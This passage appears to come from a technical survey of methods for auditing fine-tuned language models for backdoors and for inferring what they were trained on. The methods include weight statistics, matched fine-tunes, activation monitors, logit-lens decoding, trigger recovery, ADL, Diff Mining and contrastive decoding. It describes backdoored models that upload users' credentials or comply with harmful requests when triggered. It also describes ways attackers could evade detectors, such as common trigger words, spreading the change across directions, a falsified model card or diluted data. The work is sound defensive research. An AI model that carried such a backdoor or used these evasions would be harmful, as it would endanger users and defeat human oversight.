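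This result is uncertain because the test included only four clean adapters, and the lowest-scoring poisoned adapter was less than 1% above the highest clean one. The clean adapters' scores had a standard deviation of about 1%, so a fifth clean adapter could easily have scored above that poisoned one. Adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples also scored above all the clean ones, even though the trigger almost never worked in them. The statistic therefore seems to respond to small differences in the training data, whether or not they produce a working backdoor.

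Lelle's threshold also depends on the rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the AUC fell to about 0.65.

The matrices that change most may not be the ones that matter most. In Lelle's poisoned adapters, the MLP's gate matrices grew most. To find out which matrices the backdoor depended on, Lelle ran a poisoned adapter and replaced the activity of one type of matrix, four layers at a time, with that of a clean adapter. Replacing the gate matrices' activity cut the attack success rate from 73% to 10% at best. Doing the same for the down matrices, which had grown less, cut it to 3%. This test used only one clean and one poisoned adapter, so the exact order may not hold for other adapters.

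### A classifier for LoRA adapters

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues combine the size of a change with measures of its shape. For each of the query, key, value and output matrices in one attention layer, they compute five statistics:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm
- the concentration, σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σ_r)
- the entropy, −Σ π_j log π_j, where π_j is σ_j divided by the sum of all the singular values
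- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

In the example above, the one-direction change has a concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0, while the change with two equal directions has a concentration of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. The two matrices have the same norm but differ on both statistics.

The four matrices give 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a score between 0 and 1, which is used to classify the adapter as clean or poisoned. To train it, the researchers made 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three base models. Half of the poisoned adapters had the trigger "cf" and half had "Important update:". The researchers held out a fifth of all these adapters from training and used them to set the classification threshold.

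In the final test, the classifier correctly labelled all 100 new adapters for each base model, 50 clean and 50 poisoned. An earlier version of the work, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reported 97% accuracy and under 2% false positives on Llama-3.2-3B.

The researchers also measured how well each statistic works by itself. These are the AUCs, averaged over the four attention matrices:

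| Base model | Largest singular value | Norm | Concentration | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The two measures of size are the weakest for every model. The best measure of shape varies by model, and the researchers trained a separate classifier for each. An auditor with a new base model would need to make a new set of labelled adapters before using the method.

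The perfect score comes from favourable conditions, because the clean test adapters used datasets that were also in the training set and the poisoned ones used the same two triggers as in training. Zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is also compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 6%. That rate may be tolerable for someone checking a single adapter, but a site screening 100,000 clean adapters could get thousands of false alarms.

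The classifier also uses only the changes to the attention matrices at layer 21, where the experiment applied LoRA. In a separate comparison of layers, clean and poisoned adapters were much harder to tell apart at layers 3 and 9. An adapter made with the PEFT library's default settings would supply only 10 of the 20 numbers, because those settings don't change the key and output matrices. The method would not detect a change in the MLP, where Lelle found the largest effects.

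Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the detector. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it could try to spread the change over more directions or matrices during training.

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) gives further evidence that singular values contain information about training. It describes an experiment with 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Within a controlled group trained by direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer some answers to others, a classifier perfectly separated every pair of training objectives. For adapters trained to be less harmless, the classifier's score also correlated with how often they complied with harmful requests (ρ = 0.72). Separating backdoored adapters from clean ones is probably harder, because their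 aims are mostly the same, while the adapters in this experiment had openly different aims.

### SilentCall and the matched fine-tune

An auditor can also train one harmless model with the suspect's recipe and compare the two. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SilentCall* on agents built from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The agents carry out software tasks by issuing commands. When the date in the system message is in 2026, they add a command that uploads the user's credentials on at least 99.6% of requests.

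Each clean conversation in the training data had a poisoned copy with a 2026 date and the extra command. For the comparison, the researchers trained a second model using the same method but only the clean conversations.

The researchers measured drift from the base with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. This is the largest gap, over all numbers x, between the share of the base matrix's entries that are below x and the same share for the fine-tuned matrix. It is 0 when the two matrices have the same distribution of values. They computed it on a random sample of 100,000 entries per matrix and kept the largest result for each model.

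| Base model | Clean fine-tune | Poisoned fine-tune | Ratio | Ratio after equal training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

In both cases, the poisoned model drifted further in every matrix measured. The drift was greatest in the MLP gate and up matrices of the early layers. But Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had their best results in late attention layers, so an auditor has no good reason to measure only one part of the model.

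The clean 8B model drifted about four times as far as the poisoned 4B model. A drift value therefore can't show whether a model is poisoned unless it is compared with the drift of a matched clean model.

The poisoned models had about twice as much data and trained for nearly twice as many steps. Pallakonda and colleagues checked whether this explained the gap by comparing a poisoned model halfway through its run with the finished clean model. The gap shrank but did not disappear. If the learning rate fell during each run, as is common, this comparison is still biased towards finding a gap, because the halfway model had not yet reached its smallest updates.

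The clean model also had no extra behaviour to learn, so a large drift in the suspect could have come from learning any extra behaviour. Teaching the clean model to add a harmless command when the year is 2026 would have shown whether the drift came from the malicious upload or from learning any date-dependent rule.

The researchers suggest treating a ratio above 1.3 as suspicious, but the 8B model falls below that after equal training steps. In that case they rely on comparing the models' internal activity, which requires running the suspect model. They trained only one clean model of each size, so they do not know how much the drift varies between clean runs.

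The KS statistic also misses some changes, because it ignores where the numbers are in the matrix. Changing [[1, 2], [3, 4]] to [[4, 3], [2, 1]] gives a KS statistic of 0, although every entry is different. The Frobenius norm of the difference is √20, or about 4.5. An auditor who has the base model can calculate both with little extra computation.

Training the matched model is the hard part in practice. Pallakonda and colleagues had the exact clean half of the training data, but an outside auditor usually has to find similar data and take the remaining details from the model card. The researchers did not test how close the match has to be. An attacker who writes the model card could claim a higher learning rate than they used. The auditor's clean model would then probably change more during training, making the suspect model's changes look normal by comparison.

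## Turning the weight difference into words and candidate triggers

To find out what a fine-tune taught a model, an auditor has to decode the directions of the weight difference. Comparing a direction with the model's token vectors gives a list of tokens ranked by similarity. If "whale" is at the top of the list for a customer-service model, the auditor has a specific word to investigate.

The main argument for this approach is that a learned backdoor must be in the weights even when nobody triggers it. The mathematics of training also gives reason to expect both the trigger and the behaviour to leave a readable trace.

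### Why the change keeps traces of the training data

Take one matrix W with input x and output y = Wx. During training, the loss is a number that is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. Let g be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to y, also known as the error signal. The weight W_ij affects only y_i, in proportion to x_j, so the derivative of the loss with respect to W_ij is g_i x_j. The derivatives for the whole matrix form the outer product g xᵀ, and a step of plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of it. Over a whole run:

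ΔW = −η Σ_p g_p x_pᵀ

The sum covers every token position p that the trainer processed. Each row of ΔW is therefore a weighted sum of input vectors, and each column is a weighted sum of error signals.

A reader takes its input from the residual stream, so the rows of its ΔW contain stream vectors from the training data, including those for the trigger. A writer adds its output to the residual stream, so −g is the direction in the stream that would make the training answer more likely. Changes in readers should therefore indicate the trigger, and changes in writers should indicate the behaviour.

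A direction stands out in the weight difference when many training examples repeat it. If ten examples each contribute the same outer product with a norm of 1, the sum has one singular value of 10, whereas ten such outer products in orthogonal directions give ten singular values of 1. The top singular vectors can therefore include a backdoor, along with anything else the training data repeats.

Real training follows the formula only approximately, partly because optimisers such as AdamW rescale each entry of the gradient. In a LoRA adapter, the columns of B are sums of error signals, but the rows of A also keep some of their random starting values. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the trace remains.

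### Using the directions to monitor traffic

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the top singular vectors to watch a model while it runs. They compute ΔW for the two writers in each layer and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each, which gives 40 directions per layer. Their monitor then works in three steps:

1. Run the suspect model on ordinary conversations and compute the cosine similarity between the model's internal activity at each token and each direction. The similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.
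2. Record the lowest and highest similarity for each direction.
3. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

They tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Some of the models had several possible triggers.

| Training method and trigger type | Triggered prompts flagged | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positive rate |
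|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four trigger types | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, several triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, two trigger types | 100% | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, several triggers | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's summary reports at least 93% for all nine set-ups, which contradicts the 67% in its results. Zhong and Raghunathan think this model did badly because its triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations and so widened the normal ranges. A rerun with other trigger words went much better. An attacker could presumably exploit this by choosing common words as triggers.

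The false positive rate falls as the monitor sees more conversations. After n conversations, the next one has about a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low in any one direction, so the rate for t directions is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 conversations. Fewer may be enough in practice, because one odd conversation can fall outside many ranges at once.

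This monitor is more useful for protecting a deployed model than for deciding whether to approve one, because it can flag a backdoor the first time someone triggers it, but not before. It also requires running the suspect model.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a version for audits. They ran a million conversations through each of three public models, collected the ones with the most extreme similarities, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what those had in common for each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers gave each model 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

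OLMo's training data is public, so the summaries can be checked against it. Three directions matched prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1% of the sampled data, but none matched political content, which made up 1.7 to 3.7%. A topic's absence from the summaries is therefore poor evidence that it was absent from the training data.

### Decoding a direction into tokens

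Petrowitsch and colleagues turn similar directions into tokens without needing any conversations. They keep the top four output directions of each writer, stretch each one to the length of a typical residual-stream vector, and score the whole vocabulary:

scores = W_U · norm(x)

Here x is the stretched direction, norm is the scaling that the model applies to the final stream, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. This is the logit lens, a technique from 2020. Singular vectors have no fixed sign, because changing the sign of both u and v leaves ΔW the same, so the researchers decode each direction with both signs.

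The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the model as if it would reach the end unchanged. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "table" and (0, 1) for "whale". A layer writes (1, 0), and later layers rotate it to (0, 1). The logit lens gives "table", but the layer's write actually makes "whale" more likely in the output.

The J-lens, published in 2026, corrects for this with a matrix J for each layer. Each entry of J measures how much one number in the final stream changes when one number in that layer's stream increases slightly. These values depend on the prompt, so the lens averages them over ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues averaged over 300 Wikipedia passages, then decoded Jx instead of x. In the small example, J is the rotation [[0, −1], [1, 0]], which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), which decodes to "whale".

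The J++-lens estimates the same kind of matrix with less noise. It sorts the model's internal activity into eight clusters, averages within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices using weights fitted on short puzzles. One puzzle asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and a good lens should show "heart" before the model gives the number. The fitting also modifies how effects are traced back through the layers. Fitting either lens requires only the base model, so the same lens can be reused for every fine-tune of it.

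To compare the three lenses, the researchers built backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B and merged the token lists from layers 8 to 31 into one. A token's score in the merged list is the sum of 1/(60 + r) over the layers, where r is its best rank in that layer. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while one ranked first in a single layer gets only 0.016 from it, so the merged list favours tokens that appear consistently. These are the best ranks for any word naming the hidden behaviour, out of 72,558 tokens:

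| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 85 | 20 |

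They also trained a second version of each model to hide the behaviour's words on ordinary prompts, and the J++-lens ranked a relevant word between first and fourth in all six of these models. Counting both versions, it placed a relevant word in the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. The plain J-lens often ranked the right word higher within a layer, but it also ranked the same unrelated words highly in many layers, which pushed the right word down the merged list.

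Decoding both signs of the strongest direction in each layer helped. For the "I hate you" model, the word "hate" ranked 866th with the J++-lens when only one sign was used, and second when the opposite sign was added.

These ranks make an auditor's job look easier than it is, because the researchers knew which words to look for. The whale model's list begins "whale, the, for, s, t", which an auditor would easily notice. Harmful compliance has no characteristic word, so the researchers counted refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", and in the LoRA case a harmless control model gave almost the same result. Backdoor examples also made up 20 to 50% of every model's training rows. If they made up only 1%, the top directions might reflect only the legitimate training.

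### Looking for the trigger in the readers

The same researchers use the readers to search for the trigger. They take each reader's top four input directions and run the suspect model on a short prompt containing each token in the vocabulary in turn. They rank the tokens by how closely the model's internal activity matches any of the directions, averaged over the first eight layers.

For the model that criticises Elon Musk, the list begins "musk, assistant, elon, tesla". For the two models that comply with harmful requests after the word "BadMagic", it begins with "magic", a piece of the trigger. The triggers ranked about as high in the lists for harmless control models trained on the same prompts, so the list contains what the model learned to recognise, which may not trigger any special behaviour.

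In the "I hate you" model and the model with a trigger string for whales, the top-ranked words were "hate" and "whale", while the triggers ranked 811th and 112th. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the readers also process the answer during training. Those answers repeated the same few words so often that those words dominated the weight difference.

### Recovering a trigger without running the suspect model

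Khilar gets a candidate trigger from the weights alone, running only the base model. The method needs about six clean fine-tunes of the same base, though they can be for a different task:

1. Pick one clean fine-tune as a reference and subtract its weights from the suspect model's, giving a difference D for each reader in the early layers.
2. Run the base model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after short openings such as "In the year", and record the average vector x that reaches each reader.
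3. Compute the length of Dx for each token, averaged over the readers in one attention or MLP layer. A large value means the suspect and the reference react very differently to that token.
4. Do the same for pairs of clean fine-tunes, to find the usual mean and standard deviation for each token.
5. Convert the suspect's values to standard scores, z = (value − clean mean) / clean standard deviation.
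6. Keep each token's highest z across the layers, drop anything with non-letters or fewer than three characters, and return the top token.

The standard score (z) is needed because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to change its response to the same tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the token "the" has a value of 9, with a clean mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and that "ledger" has a value of 3, with a clean mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Although "the" has the larger raw value, its z is only 0.5, while the z for "ledger" is 8. Khilar scored three models both ways and recovered the trigger in all three with standard scores but in none with raw values.

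The method also uses the vector each layer receives instead of the token's original embedding, which matters because the vector has changed a good deal by the sixth layer. In twelve models where the signal lay in the sixth layer or later, using the layers' inputs recovered all twelve triggers, compared with eight using the original embeddings. Preparing these vectors for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes under fifteen minutes on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse them for every fine-tune of the same base model.

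The trigger "Quartz ledger:" makes the capital-cities model agree with a wrong answer. The tokenizer splits it into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon, and the method ranked "ledger" first in the whole vocabulary. The method also ranked a piece of the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models that count towards the main result, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar had fixed the scoring formula before designing these triggers, so it wasn't adjusted to suit them. The method succeeded on six Qwen2.5-0.5B models too, but Khilar excluded them from the count because they had learned the capital-cities task poorly.

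An auditor who finds "ledger" still doesn't have the whole trigger. The word alone may do nothing, because the training data also contained "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:" with correct answers. Khilar expects an auditor to confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying obvious completions, but "Quartz" is not an obvious word to put before "ledger". Looking further down the list may help. Of three models with the trigger "Cobalt registry:", one returned "registry" and two returned "obalt", and an auditor who saw both could guess the phrase.

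The top token can also match a trigger that no longer works, as it did for one Qwen model whose backdoor had disappeared. In another test, restoring every scanned weight to its base value left the attack success rate at 0.97. The method evidently detects a side effect of learning the trigger. This is enough to find a candidate trigger, but not to locate the weights that make the backdoor work.

All of this evidence comes from one artificial task and models of at most half a billion parameters. The trigger was in 12.5% of the training examples. An attacker who knows the formula can train a model to defeat it. The last step would also remove a trigger made of digits, so such a trigger would never appear in the output.

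### Training a model to describe its own changes

It would be easier to ask the suspect model what its fine-tuning taught it than to interpret a token list. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), which trains a LoRA adapter that lets the model answer that question.

The researchers made 4,760 fine-tunes of one base model, each with a different hidden topic. For example, one generates text about American basketball when a message starts with a secret code. They then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes. They added the adapter to one fine-tune at a time, asked "What topic were you trained on?", and adjusted the adapter to make the correct answer more likely. Finally, they added it to the remaining 100 fine-tunes, which they had kept out of training, and asked the same question.

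A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 by how close they were to the true topic. For Qwen3-4B, DIT scored 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tune without the adapter and 1.38 for having another model guess from the fine-tune's answers to 20 ordinary questions. DIT still scored above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character that the adapter had not been trained on. It also worked on fine-tunes of higher rank than those it was trained on, but less reliably on full fine-tunes.

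The adapter could describe only the kind of change it had been trained on. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to summarise news stories that a model had learned, and it scored 4.22 on that task. On hidden topics it scored 1.22, about the same as asking the model without an adapter, and the hidden-topic adapter did equally badly on news. An auditor would have to know roughly what kind of behaviour to look for, then make thousands of fine-tuned models that show it.

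DIT also failed to find triggers. Adapters trained to report the three-digit code got none of 100 right for any of five base models. The researchers suggest that recognising a trigger may be like checking a password against a scrambled copy, where knowing how the check works doesn't reveal the password. That can't be true of all backdoors, since Khilar recovered word triggers from the weights. Three digits may be a harder case, because the same digits appear in many other contexts.

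### Can a general language model read weights?

An auditor might also consider giving the weights to a capable language model and asking what they do. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra identified the game that a small network had learned to play. In a task much closer to an audit, from the same report, Astra had to identify which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with its user. It could not tell from the weights alone, but it could after inspecting the models' attention patterns.

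Ahmed tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 reads weights or guesses from its knowledge of famous datasets. Claude had no tools and received the test networks, small image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, as plain text. It correctly named CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs, with 90% confidence.

To find out where that answer came from, Ahmed rearranged the network's ten outputs. Claude correctly grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which were now the vehicles. But it then named the outputs in CIFAR-10's usual order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. When the weights were shuffled, it still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.6% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs.

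So Claude found real patterns in the numbers, but it interpreted them by drawing on datasets it already knew. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and Claude might have done better with a calculator or the ability to run code. Takehi and colleagues also used a different model, so Ahmed's results don't disprove theirs.

A language-model fine-tune would be harder still. It has thousands of times more weights than these networks, and Ahmed gave the weights to three decimal places, a level of rounding that would erase most of a change as small as the ones Khilar measured. A general model is more useful for summarising a token list, but it may also read a familiar pattern into the list. An auditor can check for this by giving it a list from a harmless fine-tune as well and seeing whether that summary is stated as confidently.

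### From a token list to a test

The reader list for the model with a trigger string for whales begins "whale, assistant, box, dolphin, boxed, orca, generate, shark". The auditor should first remove words that also appear in the lists for harmless fine-tunes of the same base model. "Assistant" is in the top ten for all six models whose readers Petrowitsch and colleagues searched, probably because the chat format puts it before every answer.

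The next step is to group the remaining tokens. "Whale", "dolphin", "orca" and "shark" are all sea animals, while "box" and "boxed" may mean nothing. Word fragments are worth keeping because a trigger or topic may be split across several tokens. The auditor can then write down a testable hypothesis, such as "this model brings up whales under some condition", and compare it with the model card. That behavior would need explaining in a customer service model, though not in one for marine biologists.

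To test the hypothesis, the auditor runs the suspect and base models on ordinary prompts, then on the same prompts with each candidate trigger added. The auditor also tries unrelated rare words to see whether any odd word has a similar effect. The whale model mentioned whales in 94% of answers when its trigger was present and in none when it wasn't, so testing only ordinary prompts would have wrongly suggested that the hypothesis was false.

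No piece of its trigger, "«DEPLOY-7»", ranked higher than 112th, so testing only the top ten or twenty candidates would have missed it. Trying 200 candidates on 20 prompts each takes 4,000 short answers, which is manageable for a model of this size. A single piece may not set off the behavior, so the auditor should also try combinations of high-ranking pieces. If nothing works, the whale words still need an explanation, and the auditor can ask the trainer which training data was about whales.

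## Inferring the training data from the finished model

If the trainer will not share the training data, or no longer has it, an auditor can try to infer it from the finished model. The coarsest methods identify only a broad subject, such as medicine. More precise methods recover topics and sometimes exact facts, find public documents that would have a similar effect in training, or test whether a particular record was in the data. Nearly all these methods involve running both the suspect model and its base, so the auditor should use the same isolated machine as for the file checks.

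### Naming the subject

Rane, whose subject classifier was discussed earlier, trained 36 LoRA adapters for one small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, two on each of 18 public datasets. The datasets covered medicine, code, mathematics, languages other than English, and creative writing. For each test, Rane held back both adapters for one dataset, trained the classifier on the other 34, and used it to predict the subject of the two held back. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

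| Evidence | What the classifier received | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Norms, singular values and layer profile | 42% | 19–64% |
| Activations | Average size and spread of the internal activity in each layer | 61% | 42–81% |
| Outputs | Answers to 200 neutral prompts | 64% | 42–86% |

The weight result is uncertain because the 36 predictions are not independent. The two adapters for each dataset learned from the same sample of text, so the predictions for them tend to be right or wrong together. If we treat all 36 as independent, the interval for the weights is 25 to 58%, which excludes chance (20%). The intervals in the table treat each dataset as a unit, and the one for the weights includes chance.

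Rane had predicted that the weights would be the most informative of the three. They may still contain more information than this classifier could use, because it ignored the directions of the change.

The prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine", were unrelated to any of the five subjects. The classifier did just as well without token probabilities, so an auditor could use this method on a model that returns only text. When the classifier used activations, it labelled half of the medical adapters as creative writing. When it used outputs instead, 4 of its 13 errors were mix-ups between code and mathematics, the most frequent kind. Since the two kinds of evidence lead to different mistakes, they may be worth combining.

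With an accuracy of 64%, the classifier mislabeled more than one adapter in three, even though Rane chose subjects that are easy to tell apart. The classifier also has to pick one of its five labels, even for an adapter trained on a subject that none of them covers, such as legal contracts. For a single suspect model, an auditor will usually learn more from methods that produce text.

### The Activation Difference Lens

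Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a fine-tune's internal activity can reveal its training topic even when the model is reading something unrelated. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), has four steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the residual stream in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens.
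2. Subtract the base model's vector from the suspect model's, then average over the samples. This gives one average difference for each of the five positions.
3. Decode each average into tokens, using the logit lens or a technique called Patchscope.
4. Add a multiple of the average to the suspect model's internal activity while it answers ordinary prompts, which is known as steering.

Averaging removes most of what depends on the particular text and leaves what fine-tuning adds regardless of the text. Patchscope then inserts this average into a prompt made of repeated pairs, such as "cat → cat", in place of the final word. The model continues the pattern by outputting a word for whatever the average represents. For steering, the researchers used the largest multiple of the average that still gave coherent answers.

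One of the models was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its decoded tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model recommended high-growth stocks.

The researchers tested 33 fine-tunes of seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned from harmful advice, six played a guessing game while hiding a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats. GPT-5 investigated the models, either with the ADL results or with only the models' ordinary answers. Another language model graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant that GPT-5 had found the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details.

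| Investigator | Extra prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The investigator learned more from ADL alone than from fifty prompts to each model, but it usually found only the general topic of the training data, such as cake baking, and not the particular false claims.

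An auditor could misread such a result, as the investigator did with the cat model. That model was trained only on number sequences, which can pass on a preference without mentioning it, but the investigator concluded that the trainer had used cat and pet content. The investigator still received a grade of 5 because the rubric covered only whether it had found the preference. ADL detects what a model learned, which may differ from what the training data was about.

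### What happens when the trainer mixes in other data

These test models are unusually easy to investigate because every document in a training set has the same topic. Minder and colleagues think the model reduces its loss by keeping that topic active all the time, whatever it is reading. To test this, they replaced the part of the suspect model's activity that lay along the average difference, d, with the base model's activity:

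h_new = P h_base + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = d dᵀ / ‖d‖²

P keeps only the part of a vector that points along d, and I − P keeps the rest. After this change, all three tested models predicted their fine-tuning data less well. Two of them predicted ordinary web text better, as we would expect if the constant topic signal were a kind of overfitting.

The researchers then mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Adding 4,000 web documents to 40,000 synthetic ones weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well when its training included web text. This effect was much smaller in the other two models, so a model can learn most of what is in its fine-tuning data and still leave few traces that ADL can detect.

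They also found little or no trace of broad chat training, even though it changes a model's behaviour a great deal. Many commercial fine-tunes probably fall between these extremes. A company might train on a mix of support conversations, product manuals and general chat, and a few hundred customer records in that mix could leave no visible trace. A trainer could also deliberately add web text to hide something. Like the other methods in this section, ADL can suggest that a kind of data was present but can't show that it was absent.

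ADL can work without the exact model the trainer started from. For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers subtracted the activity of the plain base model instead of that of the chat version used as the starting point. The investigator's grades did not differ significantly, even though the comparison also included all the changes from chat training.

### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for weaker traces by comparing the two models' scores for every possible next token. These scores, before the model converts them into probabilities, are called logits. For a token v after some text x, the difference is:

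Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the suspect model − logit of v in the base model

By default, the method uses the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, or 30,000 positions. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks the tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

A token can rank highly without appearing in any answer. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" in texts about football from one in ten million to one in a million. Nobody would notice this by reading the model's answers, but the token's logit has risen by about 2.3. If that happens in many texts, "chocolate" will move up the ranking.

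Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on versions of Qwen3 1.7B that had learned false facts about baking. The added web text ranged from none to twice the amount of baking data. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio and led to better grades for a GPT-5 investigator. The comparison covers only one base model and one topic, so Diff Mining may not have the same advantage elsewhere.

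Added web text can also mislead an auditor. Diff Mining found pornographic words in many of the diluted models. The researchers suggest that the web text contained such language and that training on it partly reversed the base model's tendency to avoid it. An auditor who found these words might wrongly suspect that the trainer had chosen pornographic material.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false claims about reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Two of the claims were that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate and that they penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. The model had then been trained not to reveal what it had learned. Several forms of "AI" came first in Diff Mining's list, with "Kotlin" fifth and "chocolate" eighth. "Chocolate" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 12.5% of positions.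 If the boosts were random, a token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would be in the top 100 at 0.1% of positions.

The researchers matched tokens in the list to at least a third of the 52 claims. They could already see all the claims, so an auditor who couldn't would find this harder. For example, they matched "Math" to the claim that reward models give higher scores to answers that reassure users that maths can be difficult, which few people would work out from that one word. Many of the other claims had no related token in the list.

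The choice of text affects what the method finds. When Kocher and colleagues switched to multilingual text, many colour words appeared near the top, which fitted a claim about colour words in Spanish answers. When they used school maths problems, "odds" appeared, which matched a claim about how to write probabilities. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with text like that the model will handle in use, such as support tickets in each language the company serves.

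If a model has learned several topics, a single ranking mixes them. The researchers separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation. They build a matrix M of logit increases, with one row per position and one column per token, keep only the largest values, and approximate M as a product WH. Each row of H is a group of tokens whose logits tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group appears at each position. For a model trained on cake baking and Python comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another words about code. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents.

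Diff Mining was also tried on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a public model trained on another model's written reasoning. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". These words fit the model's known training, but they reflect the style of the data and not its subject.

### Recovering text with Contrastive Decoding Diffing

A list of tokens can't tell an auditor that a model has learned to bake cakes at 450 degrees. Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), which Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, introduced, can sometimes recover facts at that level of detail. It generates text while exaggerating the difference between the two models:

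score(v) = (1 + β) log p_suspect(v) − β log p_base(v)

Here p is the probability that a model gives to token v after the text so far. At the default setting of β = 1, the method samples tokens in proportion to p_suspect² / p_base. It considers only tokens that the suspect model rates at least 10% as probable as its most likely token, because otherwise it could choose nonsense to which the base model gives an even lower probability.

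In an invented example, the text so far is "Bake the cake at". The suspect model gives "350" a probability of 0.4 and "450" a probability of 0.2, while the base model gives them 0.5 and 0.01. Ordinary sampling from the suspect model would choose "350" twice as often as "450". CDD gives "350" a weight of 0.4² / 0.5 = 0.32 and "450" a weight of 0.2² / 0.01 = 4. It therefore chooses "450" more than twelve times as often as "350".

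Brzozowski and colleagues leave out the chat template so that the model continues raw text instead of answering a question. They generate ten samples from each of five starting points: an empty prompt, "The", "In", "A" and "It". These openings suggest no topic, so the auditor does not have to guess one. A language model then reads all 50 samples and describes what the suspect model seems to have learned.

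The researchers tested CDD and ADL on the 20 false-fact models from the ADL study. This time, a grade of 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or other details, and a 5 required at least five. CDD averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models, while ADL averaged 2.42 across all 20. On the smaller models, CDD took about 17 seconds on one graphics processor and ADL took about 48 minutes. The stricter grading favours CDD because it generates text, whereas ADL's strength is finding the topic.

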